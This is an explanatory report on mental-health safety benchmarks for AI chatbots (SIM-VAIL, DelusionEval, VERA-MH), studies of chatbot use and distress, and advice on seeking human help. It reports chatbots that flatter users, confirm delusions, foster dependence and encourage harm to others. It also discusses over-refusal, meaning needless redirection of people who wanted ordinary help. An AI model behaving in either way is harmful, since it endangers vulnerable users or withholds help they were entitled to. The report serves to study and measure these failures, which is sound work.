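The broadest of these tests is SIM-VAIL, which Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues published in August 2026 in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. VAIL stands for vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, a series of replies that each seem supportive but together reinforce the process behind a user's particular difficulty. The reassurance loop in OCD is one example. An earlier version of the paper, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026),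 gives an example from mania, in which a user describes exciting plans that leave little time for sleep, the chatbot responds enthusiastically, and the user takes on more and sleeps even less.

Each conversation in SIM-VAIL involves three models: one plays the user, one is the chatbot being tested, and one scores the replies as the judge. The researchers gave each simulated user one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or insecure attachment. They paired each vulnerability with six intents (what the user wants from the conversation) to make 30 profiles. The supplement to *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* contains the instructions for all 30, and the table summarises those for OCD.

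| Intent | What the simulated user with OCD does |
|---|---|
| Belief validation | Asks whether having violent or taboo thoughts makes them dangerous or immoral |
| Reassurance and avoidance | Asks for guarantees that a feared event won't happen, and asks again whenever doubt returns |
| Dependence | Treats the chatbot as their main way of calming anxiety and hints that they need to check in often |
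| Minimisation | Describes distressing, time-consuming rituals as just being careful |
| Risky action | Asks for help making checking or cleaning rituals more efficient |
| Glorification | Presents the rituals as proof of exceptional responsibility or moral purity |

Each of the 30 profiles was used in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. The chatbots were two versions each of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and one version of Llama. A conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the model playing the user decided that the chatbot had failed. The median length was eight turns. The simulated users could express suicidal thoughts or paranoia but were instructed not to ask for methods of self-harm or violence.

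The judge gave the chatbots more than 90,000 turn-by-turn ratings, from 1 to 10, on 13 dimensions of mental health risk. These included sycophancy, reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging dependence and playing down symptoms. The main results use a general dimension called "concerning behavior", on which 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

### Which conversations went worst

Chatbots gave the most concerning replies to simulated users with psychosis or mania, less concerning replies to those with depression or insecure attachment, and the least concerning to those with OCD. Of the six intents tested, replies were most concerning when users glorified an extreme state, showed dependence on the chatbot, or sought permission or help for something risky. They were least concerning when users sought reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy users with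 the same six intents. Replies to these users were significantly less concerning, so the problem was more than a general willingness to go along with any user.

The average for OCD is low, but dependence and risky action are exceptions, probably because a request for a faster checking routine looks like a request for practical help, which chatbots are very good at giving. But when a user asks whether unwanted thoughts make them dangerous, the accurate answer is also comforting.

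That makes the low score for reassurance hard to interpret. The instructions for the doctors who later checked the judge's ratings include a sample reply to someone frightened by thoughts of stabbing their girlfriend. The reply says their distress suggests they don't want to act on the thoughts, and it recommends a therapist. The instructions class this as safe, which is right for a first answer, but by the tenth time the same reply could be part of the compulsion. The judge did score reassurance loops, as well as each conversation as a whole, but ten turns in one sitting are very different from asking every night for a month. The OCD result is good evidence that chatbots seldom say anything dangerous to these users, but much weaker evidence that they don't keep the disorder going.

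Concerning behaviour generally increased as conversations went on, steeply in mania and psychosis and more gradually in the other three. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns. In some, the risk stayed low throughout. In others, it built up gradually, jumped after the first turn and stayed high, or rose and then fell as the chatbot recovered. Testing only the first reply would miss the gradual cases, and testing only the last could miss the recoveries.

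Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Newer versions were generally safer than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Both the preprint and the published paper report this exception.

The type of harm varied too. With depression, OCD and insecure attachment, it tended to involve dependence, avoidance and reassurance. With mania and psychosis, it tended to be more overt, such as encouraging harm to others. Fixing one problem might therefore make another worse. The preprint's abstract presents such trade-offs as a finding, but the published paper says only that safety improvements may involve them. It gives a hypothetical example in which a developer makes a chatbot more empathetic to reduce overtly harmful replies, and users then become more dependent on it.

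This could well happen, but most risks seem to rise and fall together. A chatbot that scored badly on one of the 13 dimensions usually scored badly on most of the others, and a single scale running from good therapeutic quality to generally concerning behaviour accounted for 62.4% of the variation in scores.

### Replacing one reply

Rising scores don't prove there is a loop. An anonymous reviewer objected in the *Peer Review File* that the scores would also rise if a chatbot got worse with any user in crisis, whatever that user wrote. The team responded with two experiments.

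The researchers looked in each conversation for the first reply that scored at least 7 for concerning behaviour. They left out Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had produced only two suitable conversations. The other eight chatbots had held 720 conversations, and 482 of these, about two-thirds, qualified.

In one experiment, the researchers replaced the user's message just before the concerning reply with a calmer version and had the chatbot answer again. The new answers were much less concerning, so the chatbots were reacting to what the user wrote. In the other, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and continued the conversation from both versions. The chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version, and a difference was still detectable over five further turns.

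One better reply improved a bad conversation modestly but did not make it a good one. The *Peer Review File* gives a gap of 0.68 points on the ten-point scale at the next reply and 0.42 at the fifth. This fits the finding from real transcripts that a chatbot's earlier messages strongly influence its later ones.

A full loop also requires the chatbot's reply to change the user. The experiment shows little about this because the model playing the user was instructed to keep pursuing its intent. The simulated user became only slightly less forceful after the safer reply. A real person might feel relieved, argue, or close the app and phone a friend.

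### Do doctors agree with the scores?

An AI judge is useful only if its scores resemble those of experts, so Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate 375 of the exchanges without telling them which chatbot had replied or how the judge had scored it. The doctors' 488 ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the judge's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchange was 0.41.

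The judge therefore agreed with a doctor at least as well as another doctor did. But the doctors didn't agree with each other very closely, which suggests that "concerning" is hard to rate from a single exchange. Few were known to be specialists in mental health, since most didn't disclose a specialty and most of those who did were family doctors. Weilnhammer, who is a psychiatrist, also scored a third of the full conversations, and agreement was stronger, but he had helped design the test.

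The doctors rated 80% of the simulated users' messages as broadly plausible or genuine, and 1% as clearly artificial. But they saw one message at a time, so they couldn't judge whether a whole conversation developed as it would with a real person.

Models may also score their own replies too leniently. When four of the tested models acted as judges, they gave their own replies lower concern scores than other judges did. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user and scored individual turns, while another Claude model scored whole conversations. When the researchers repeated the test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 as both user and judge, Sonnet's score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's score of 3.02, but GPT-5's score comes from the main test, which used Claude models, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

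### Real transcripts and suicide risk

Two other tests make different compromises.

| Test | Source of the user's messages | What the judge looks for | Variety of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIM-VAIL | A language model | 13 dimensions of mental health risk | 30 profiles |
| DelusionEval | Transcripts of real conversations | 16 behaviours linked to delusions | 18 people |
| VERA-MH | A language model | Safe responses to suicide risk | 10 profiles |

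DelusionEval uses the words of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, so it doesn't depend on simulated users being realistic. Moore and colleagues selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. At each user message, the model being tested receives the real conversation so far and writes the next reply. A judge scores this reply, and the test then returns to the original transcript. However, nobody can know how the user would have answered the new reply.

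In the original transcripts, 86.2% of the chatbot replies scored for delusional behaviour showed it. Every model tested had a lower rate, but this comparison overstates the improvement because the researchers had chosen these passages for being harmful. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, and when the researchers ran it again on the same passages, its rate was only 50.3%. GPT-5.4's rate was still much lower, at 15.6%.

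Newer and larger models were not consistently better. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher rate of delusional replies (64.1%) than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (56.0%). Claude Opus 4.7 showed relational behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, in 27.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 13.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A Grok model newer than those in SIM-VAIL had the highest rates of relational behaviour and of facilitating harm. Two very different methods have now found problems with Grok, which makes each result more credible. OpenAI and Google supported the study.

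VERA-MH covers only suicide risk. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated ratings with those of clinicians. Language models played ten adults in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The adults varied in how suicidal they were and how openly they spoke about it. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive and respected the limits of AI.

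Agreement among the clinicians was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the AI judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. These figures use a different statistic from SIM-VAIL's correlations, but they suggest closer agreement than SIM-VAIL found. A probable reason is that the clinicians had training and answered specific questions, such as whether the chatbot had asked directly about safety. They also all worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that developed the test, so they may have had the same habits.

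In only 1.5% of the ratings, a chatbot was judged to have dangerously failed to notice possible risk, but in 53.3% it was judged to have failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. A chatbot may respond sympathetically to "I can't see the point any more" and offer a helpline without ever asking what the person means.

The automated version also has weaknesses. It caught 77% to 85% of the behaviour that clinicians considered potentially very harmful, depending on the model used as judge. The clinicians found the simulated users' way of communicating only somewhat realistic, and some noticed that the users repeated themselves. Bentley and colleagues have since changed the simulation to reduce the repetition. The users' openness matched their instructions in just 36.5% of ratings. Openness matters because people who only hint at suicidal thoughts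 are the hardest to recognise.

### Obvious crises and subtle signs

The company mpathic, founded by clinical psychologists, released tests for suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation in May 2026. *Chatbots are becoming mental health tools before they are ready* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading models were generally good at recognising direct suicide threats. They were less reliable when the signs were indirect, such as passing remarks about dieting, withdrawal or hopelessness. In the misinformation test, the most common harmful behaviour was building on a user's belief without questioning it enough.

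According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026), 50 clinicians designed the suicide test's 300 role plays, each 10 to 15 turns long. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored best overall, which supports its good result in SIM-VAIL. All the models did worse on eating disorders. Someone starving themselves may talk about discipline or clean eating, and a chatbot that praises their willpower could encourage the illness.

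mpathic has a commercial interest in these findings. GeekWire describes it as a startup that helps AI companies stress-test their models, and mpathic (2026) advertises that it works directly with leading AI labs. It benefits if developers conclude that they need clinicians' help, and it may also want to avoid offending potential customers. Its main finding is still plausible, and VERA-MH points to a possible reason. A hint usually calls for a follow-up question, and chatbots often didn't ask one.

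### Why needless refusals count as failures

Suppose 100 people write to each of two chatbots, and 20 of them are at serious risk. Chatbot A tells everyone to see a professional and gives no other help. Chatbot B gives a harmful reply to two of the 20 and needlessly turns away four of the other 80. A test that counts only harmful replies gives A a perfect score, although it failed the 80 people who wanted ordinary help, such as with sleeping before an exam or wording an apology.

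This is over-refusal, which means withholding help or sending the user elsewhere when an ordinary reply was safe and wanted. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, published in 2026 alongside a $5 million grant programme, advises researchers to measure over-refusal as well as harm. Anthropic has a stake in how others test chatbots because it makes Claude, but its argument doesn't depend on that. Needless referrals can also upset users, as they did the Reddit user who kept receiving crisis links while trying to correct a factual error.

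SIM-VAIL's judge rated unjustified refusals, but not as one of the 13 mental health dimensions. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for raising the alarm when there is no sign of risk, though only as a minor fault.

A chatbot can also avoid harmful statements but do little to help someone in danger. In DelusionEval, the small model Qwen3.5-9B had the lowest rate of sycophancy, 9.9%, and one of the lowest rates of delusional replies, so it would have ranked among the best models if only harmful statements had been counted. But when users talked about harming themselves or others, it discouraged them in only 5.0% of cases, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

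### From test scores to ordinary use

Two-thirds of the SIM-VAIL conversations with eight chatbots contained a seriously concerning reply. The model playing the user was trying to provoke a failure, which most people don't do, so the figure doesn't show what share of vulnerable people receive such a reply. The University of Oxford, where some of the researchers work, warns against using the results to estimate how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use.

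Other features of the test may make chatbots look safer than they are. The conversations lasted only ten turns, while Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT for weeks, and risk was still rising in many of them when they ended. The researchers also tested the models through a programming interface instead of the apps that most people use. An app may add safeguards that catch a bad reply, but it may also have a memory feature that brings back an old delusion. Anthropic advises against drawing conclusions about one form of access from tests of the other.

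The rankings also go out of date quickly. The nine chatbots in SIM-VAIL came out between May 2024 and September 2025. All now have successors, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o, so the scores are a poor guide to which chatbot to use today. The method should stay useful longer, because the researchers have released their code and conversations, and anyone can run the same 30 profiles against a new model.

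Repeating these tests would still not measure the effect on a person. A simulated user can't lose sleep or stop seeing friends, so even a very high score shows only that a reply looks likely to do harm.

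## Do distressed people get better or worse after using chatbots?

In the largest experiments so far, people who talked to a chatbot for a few weeks felt, on average, much the same at the end. In surveys, chatbot users are more distressed than other people, at least partly because distressed people are more likely to use chatbots. Medical records and real conversations contain cases of apparent harm and apparent benefit, but don't show how common either is.

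### Why chatbot users report more distress

*Scientists observe “striking” link between social AI chatbots and psychological distress* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 5,663 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland. In autumn 2023, researchers asked them whether they used "chatbot friends" such as Replika. Users reported more psychological distress than non-users in all six countries and more loneliness in four. In France, users also reported higher self-esteem.

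The link between chatbot use and distress has three possible explanations. Distress may lead people to chatbots, since someone who is awake and worrying at 3 a.m. has few people to talk to. Chatbots may also cause distress, for example by giving repeated reassurance that keeps an anxious person coming back for more. Or something else, such as losing a job, may cause both by giving a person more to worry about and more empty hours to spend with a chatbot.

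The first explanation could produce a large gap by itself. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are distressed and that chatbots have no effect on anyone's mood. If half of the distressed people and a fifth of the others use chatbots, then 100 of the 260 users (38%) are distressed, compared with 100 of the 740 non-users (14%). In a survey, users would be nearly three times as likely to be distressed as non-users.

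The same problem can make a chatbot look better than it is. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compared users and non-users of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, among people with chronic health conditions. Two or more urgent care visits were reported by 9.5% of users and 23.3% of non-users. But users were also more likely to take their medication reliably (91.7% versus 76.4%). Ash may have helped with that, but people who take their medication reliably are probably also more likely to keep using a health app.

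### Following companion users for a year

Some Character.AI users seem to do well and others badly, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The researchers surveyed 1,131 users, 244 of whom donated chat transcripts. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet more than 80% of the donated chats involved seeking emotional or social support. Intense use at first appeared to go with higher well-being, and people who found their use meaningful or felt proud of it scored well. But intense use went with lower well-being among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, especially if they had come for companionship.

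This study still looked at users at only one point in time, so it couldn't show whether the chats or the isolation came first. Members of the same team later surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Living with AI Companions*). Heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those who did had lower well-being at follow-up. Less time spent with other people in person accounted for most of this link.

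The effect was small. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average would be expected to have well-being about 0.03 standard deviations lower through continued use. The order of events is also uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey. A man whose partner left him in the spring might see fewer people, talk to his companion chatbot more and feel worse by autumn, even if the chatbot caused none of it. The six-country survey also found no link between using chatbot friends and how much face-to-face contact people had. This is some evidence against the idea that companion chatbots replace human company, although the survey compared users with non-users, not heavy users with light ones.

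*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* repeatedly tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months to test whether chatbot use predicted loneliness and whether loneliness predicted chatbot use. The results depended on how loneliness was measured. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use didn't significantly predict a later loss of connection.

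Loneliness could lead people to use a chatbot that then makes them a little lonelier. But the evidence that lonely people seek out chatbots is better than the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier, because the second finding depends on the choice of questionnaire and comes from an analysis the researchers describe as exploratory.

### Apparent harm in Danish psychiatric records

Most of these surveys miss people who are seriously ill. A Danish team looked for them in the records of a psychiatric service covering a region of about 1.4 million people. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that the team searched more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The search terms were "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings of "ChatGPT", which the team got by asking ChatGPT.

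The search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently, discussed any disagreements, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions appeared to worsen in 11 of them. Six had worse suicidal thoughts or had asked about ways to injure themselves, and five with eating disorders had used a chatbot to fixate on calories. A few had worse mania or used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. Thirty-two patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 used them for practical tasks.

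Neither available total turns the 38 into a sensible estimate of risk. Dividing by all 54,000 patients gives 0.07%, which is probably far too low for the same reason as the Vanderbilt count. If only one patient in 20 had used a chatbot, there would have been 2,700 users, over 20 times as many as the search found. Dividing by the 126 patients the search found gives 30%, which is probably too high, because a doctor is more likely to mention a chatbot when something has gone wrong.

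Counts of helpful cases also need careful interpretation. *Chatbots are ‘constantly validating everything’ even when you’re suicidal* (Gioino, 2026) contrasts "only 32" helpful cases with the nearly 54,000 records searched, but the 38 harmful cases are also few compared with that total.

The notes can't establish that chatbots made anyone worse, and neither can the reports of "AI psychosis" reviewed in *The Parallel Consultation*. The number of worrying notes rose over time, but Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff.

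In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard nevertheless urges caution for people with severe conditions such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This seems reasonable, because advice to be careful requires less evidence than a causal claim, and a worsening delusion can be very dangerous.

### How often real conversations go wrong

Clinical records cover only people who reach a doctor. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the conversations and summarise the patterns.

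One rating, "reality distortion potential", measured the chance that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false, on a four-level scale from none to severe. A conversation was rated severe if Claude confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) were rated severe. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. If there were 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 a day with severe potential for distortion and more than 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

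Sharma and colleagues also looked beyond potential harm for signs that users had actually adopted a false belief or acted on one. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held the belief. In another 0.018%, users had done something that went against their own values. In many of the examples, they had sent a message Claude drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because someone who discovers the mistake a week later may never tell Claude.

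The 0.076% figure is approximate for other reasons. It covers both confirming delusions and inventing facts, which can be much less serious. The ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and by that measure "severe" would count as agreeing with "moderate". The figure is also a share of conversations, not people. One person in a long spiral could account for dozens of them, and someone who talks to Claude every day has hundreds of chances a year to get a bad reply.

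The rate across all conversations is also much too low for people who are upset, such as someone asking whether to leave their husband. About 40% of the conversations were about software, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The share was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is doing people good.

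### Trials of general-purpose chatbots

A randomised trial deals with the selection problem by assigning chatbots to participants at random. This should spread distressed people fairly evenly across the groups, so a later difference between groups probably comes from the chatbots.

In one of the two largest trials, researchers at OpenAI and MIT tested ChatGPT with the GPT-4o model (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). In the other, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute adjusted the internal workings of Meta's Llama model to make it warmer or colder (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). A much smaller pilot, *GenAI-DBT* (2026), included a general-purpose chatbot in a comparison of ways to practise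 mindfulness.

| Trial | People enrolled | Length and use | What it compared | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 2,539 US adults | 28 days, at least 5 minutes a day | Text or two kinds of voice; personal, non-personal or open topics | 981 (39%) |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks, 5 to 10 minutes each weekday | Warmer or colder AI; emotional or political topics; memory or no memory | 89% |
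| *GenAI-DBT* | 45 university students | 30 days | Mindfulness AI, general-purpose chatbot or static website | 42 (93%) |

In the British trial, the AI's warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of about 0.05 either way. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th.

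The emotional conversations may have done less good than the political ones, rather than causing harm. Kirk and colleagues also had a separate group of 1,506 people talk to the AI only once and return a month later. People who had discussed politics all month felt better than this group, and people who had discussed their emotions felt about the same as it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

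Warmer versions of the AI improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 percentage points more than colder versions did, but this advantage shrank over the month. As with Assistant A in the invented example, relief after each conversation didn't bring lasting improvement.

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants became slightly less lonely over the month but socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who could choose any topic, by 0.03 points on a four-point scale, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.06 points on a five-point scale. People who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, although these advantages faded with heavier use.

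The trial's best-known finding is that people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier (coefficient 0.03), socialised less and depended on it more (0.10). However, participants chose how long to continue after the required five minutes, and those having a lonely month may have talked for longer. So although the trial was randomised, this finding has the same weakness as a survey.

Fang and colleagues also lost or excluded 61% of the people who enrolled, and their rules removed anyone who skipped three days in a row. Someone who stopped because ChatGPT had upset them would have been missing from the analysis. The British trial lost far fewer people, which makes its findings of little or no effect more convincing.

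Use was also light in the OpenAI and MIT trial. Participants averaged just over five minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, whereas Allan Brooks spent more than ten hours a day with ChatGPT at his worst.

The student pilot study is too small to support firm conclusions. Its groups differed more in how they engaged with the material than in how they said they felt, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference in feelings.

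### Comfort for people who have nobody else

Chatbots can ease loneliness for a while. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, keeping a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, people who texted an AI companion every day became less lonely, but those who texted a randomly chosen human peer improved more. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

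Many people have no friendly peer or therapist to talk to. Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and neuroscientist, told Gioino that the vast majority of people who could and should be in mental health care are not. He said it was unknown how far chatbots had been "remarkably helpful to a lot of people". For someone on a waiting list with nobody to phone, the alternative to a chatbot is another evening alone, so a chatbot could be worth having even if it does worse than a friend would.

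It is unclear whether people with few others to confide in benefit from using a chatbot over several months. They arguably have the most to gain, but the Stanford researchers found the least encouraging pattern among them. These users might have felt just as bad, or worse, without Character.AI. None of the trials in the table recruited people because they lacked other support, so the trials' average results are weak evidence about this group.

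### Why a supervised app is a different case

Trials of apps designed for mental health have found some modest benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested one such app, Flourish, on students at several institutions. Compared with the control group, students who used it for about 5 to 20 minutes a week had small gains in positive feelings, calm and well-being, each with a standardised effect of 0.04. Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. The students weren't patients, so many probably had little room to improve on those measures.

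Studies without a comparison group are harder to interpret. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026) followed users of the Ash app through their first four weeks and presents its findings as preliminary evidence of the app's potential. Some of the researchers worked for the company behind Ash. Participants started with below-average life satisfaction. People often download such an app during a difficult period, and these periods tend to pass, so some users would probably have improved without it.

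Several trials have also reported that nobody was harmed. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, a pilot of a chatbot used alongside group therapy, reported no serious adverse events. It also notes that Heinz and colleagues reported none in their trial of Therabot, another chatbot built for therapy. These results are encouraging, but small trials can easily miss uncommon harms. If none of 100 participants comes to harm, the true rate could still be about 3%.

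Even a larger trial of such an app wouldn't show that a general assistant is safe, because a good result would reflect the whole arrangement, including the therapists. In the student pilot, therapists could monitor the conversations, and any mention of self-harm or abuse triggered immediate follow-up by a person. The app had a limited job, and the students knew that it couldn't diagnose them. If it had begun to agree with a student's delusion, a therapist might have noticed that week. Nobody routinely monitors conversations this way when someone asks an ordinary assistant about a tax form and ends up discussing whether their family is real.

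### What averages hide and trials leave out

Even if a chatbot's average effect is zero, it can seriously harm some users. Suppose 1,000 people use a chatbot for a month, and it makes 20 of them worse by one standard deviation and the other 980 better by 0.02 standard deviations, which is too little to notice. The average change is almost zero.

Kirk and colleagues looked for a minority of this kind by tracking how each participant's feelings changed. In 23% of participants, sadness at ending conversations grew even as they came to like the AI less and find it less engaging. The researchers call this a sign of possible dependency. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 given a warmer AI instead of a colder one, or for every 11 when the warmer AI also discussed emotional topics. The pattern isn't a diagnosis, and nobody knows whether it leads to lasting problems. It didn't show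 up in the average scores for emotional health.

Trials are even less likely to detect rare crises. If a month of chatbot use caused a crisis in one person in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that none occurred in a trial with 981 participants. If one did occur, the researchers could hardly tell whether the chatbot had caused it.

None of these trials measured how people felt after a chatbot told them something false, blamed them for its mistake or reversed its answer. The OpenAI and MIT trial measured loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. The woman who mistook her cyst for cancer because of a chatbot could have had a terrible night without changing her answers to any of those four questionnaires from the week before. The two large trials also didn't measure whether people asked for reassurance more often or became more convinced of a false belief.

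Both large trials recruited adults from the general population, so we can't learn anything from them about teenagers, and can learn very little about people with OCD, mania or psychosis. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) examined whether lonely people and those with mental health struggles might be more susceptible, but it lasted only three weeks, tested a companion chatbot and concentrated on people's social lives. George Mallon kept checking for months after his cancer scare, so a three-week trial would have ended long before he stopped.

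## When should someone turn to another person?

For someone who is upset and deciding whether to close the chatbot and phone somebody, guidance from health services and charities is more practical than a trial's average results, which can't settle an individual case. Most of this guidance covers either mental health crises or chatbot use, so combining the two takes some judgement.

### Signs that human help is needed

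*Where to get urgent help for mental health*, from Britain's National Health Service, sorts crises by urgency but doesn't mention chatbots. The American Psychological Association's *Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots and Wellness Applications* (2025) and a 2026 guide to AI from the British charity Mind list signs of unhealthy chatbot use but don't rank them. The table combines all three, with the most urgent situations first.

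| Situation | Whom to contact | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has taken an overdose or is seriously injured, or a person can't keep themselves or others safe | Emergency services or a hospital emergency department, immediately | NHS |
| A person needs urgent help, but nobody is in immediate danger | A crisis line or an urgent doctor's appointment, the same day | NHS; "same day" is inferred |
| A person struggles to tell what is real, or chatbot use is disrupting their sleep or work | A doctor or therapist, within days | Signs from Mind and the American Psychological Association; timing inferred |
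| A person keeps asking for the same reassurance or checking the same symptom | A doctor or therapist | Mind |
| A person wants to stop a medicine because of a chatbot's advice | The prescriber or a pharmacist, before changing the dose | Inferred |
| A person still feels upset or ashamed, or is about to base a decision on a chatbot's claim | Someone they trust | Inferred |

In Britain, people can call 999 in an emergency, or call 111 and choose the mental health option if they need urgent help. In the United States, they can call or text 988, the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. Someone who has suicidal thoughts and intends to act on them can't count on staying safe, so the first row applies to them.

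People don't have to be suicidal to call 111. EPUT's *What happens when I call?*, from an NHS trust in Essex, lists excessive worry and feeling unable to cope among the possible signs of a crisis, along with thoughts of self-harm and hearing voices. The NHS assures callers that they won't be wasting anyone's time.

Poor sleep can mean different things. Most people would sleep badly after reading that they have cancer. But someone who has hardly slept for several nights, doesn't feel tired and is full of plans may be manic, and it would be sensible to call for help the same day.

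People with a delusion often can't see that anything is wrong, so the most useful sign can be that someone else is worried. Allan Brooks's brother suspected mania while Brooks was still asking ChatGPT whether he was sane. The American Psychological Association asks parents and carers to watch for changes in sleep, withdrawal from other people and mentions of an AI friend, and to speak to a professional if they are concerned. Partners and housemates can watch for the same signs.

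Syracuse University's *Safer Use of AI in Mental Health* advises against using AI for any medication advice. The American Psychological Association wants patients to tell their clinicians which AI tools they use, so the clinicians can spot guidance that conflicts with the treatment plan. This advice suggests that users should call their prescriber before acting on what a chatbot says about a medicine. That is an inference, but a safe one, because stopping some psychiatric medicines suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. If the chatbot is right about a side effect, the prescriber can change the dose or the drug.

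None of these organisations lists shame after a chatbot's mistake as a warning sign. But Samaritans, which runs a British listening service, suggests that chatbot users consider reaching out to friends or family, and Mind recommends talking to people about how AI makes them feel. A friend may not know whether a chatbot's claim is true, but can notice that the person hasn't eaten or is about to send an email they'll regret.

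### What to do after a frightening answer

The woman with the scan report could do five things at midnight:

1. Stop asking the chatbot about the phrase. Its next answer would add little evidence.
2. Copy out the exact phrase from the report and, separately, what the chatbot claimed it meant. By morning she may remember only the word "cancer".
3. Plan to read the phrase to someone who can see her records, such as her GP (family doctor) or the clinic that did the scan.
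4. Put off anything that would be hard to undo, such as emailing her employer.
5. Tell one person what happened.

Two of the five steps, checking the claim and telling someone, come from published advice. The charity Mind recommends checking what AI says about health with a GP or a trusted website such as the NHS's. The other three steps are inferences from how chatbots and reassurance work, and nobody has tested all five together.

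The advice to wait before making a decision doesn't extend to medical care. Someone with severe chest pain should call an ambulance regardless of a chatbot's assessment, especially since ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of about half the emergencies in one test.

The same steps work for claims that are exciting instead of frightening. NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) describes James, a man from New York State who came to believe that ChatGPT was alive. He spent $900 on a computer setup to free it from OpenAI, and kept the plan secret in case the company shut the chatbot down. Waiting another day would have done no harm if the chatbot had already been alive for months. Secrecy also gave his friends no chance to object, so it is a good idea to tell someone about a plan that depends on secrecy.

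### Asking a second chatbot

A different chatbot can help settle a question of fact, as Gemini eventually did for Brooks, because it starts without the conversation that produced the first answer. This works best when the user starts a new chat, asks a neutral question and leaves out what the first chatbot claimed.

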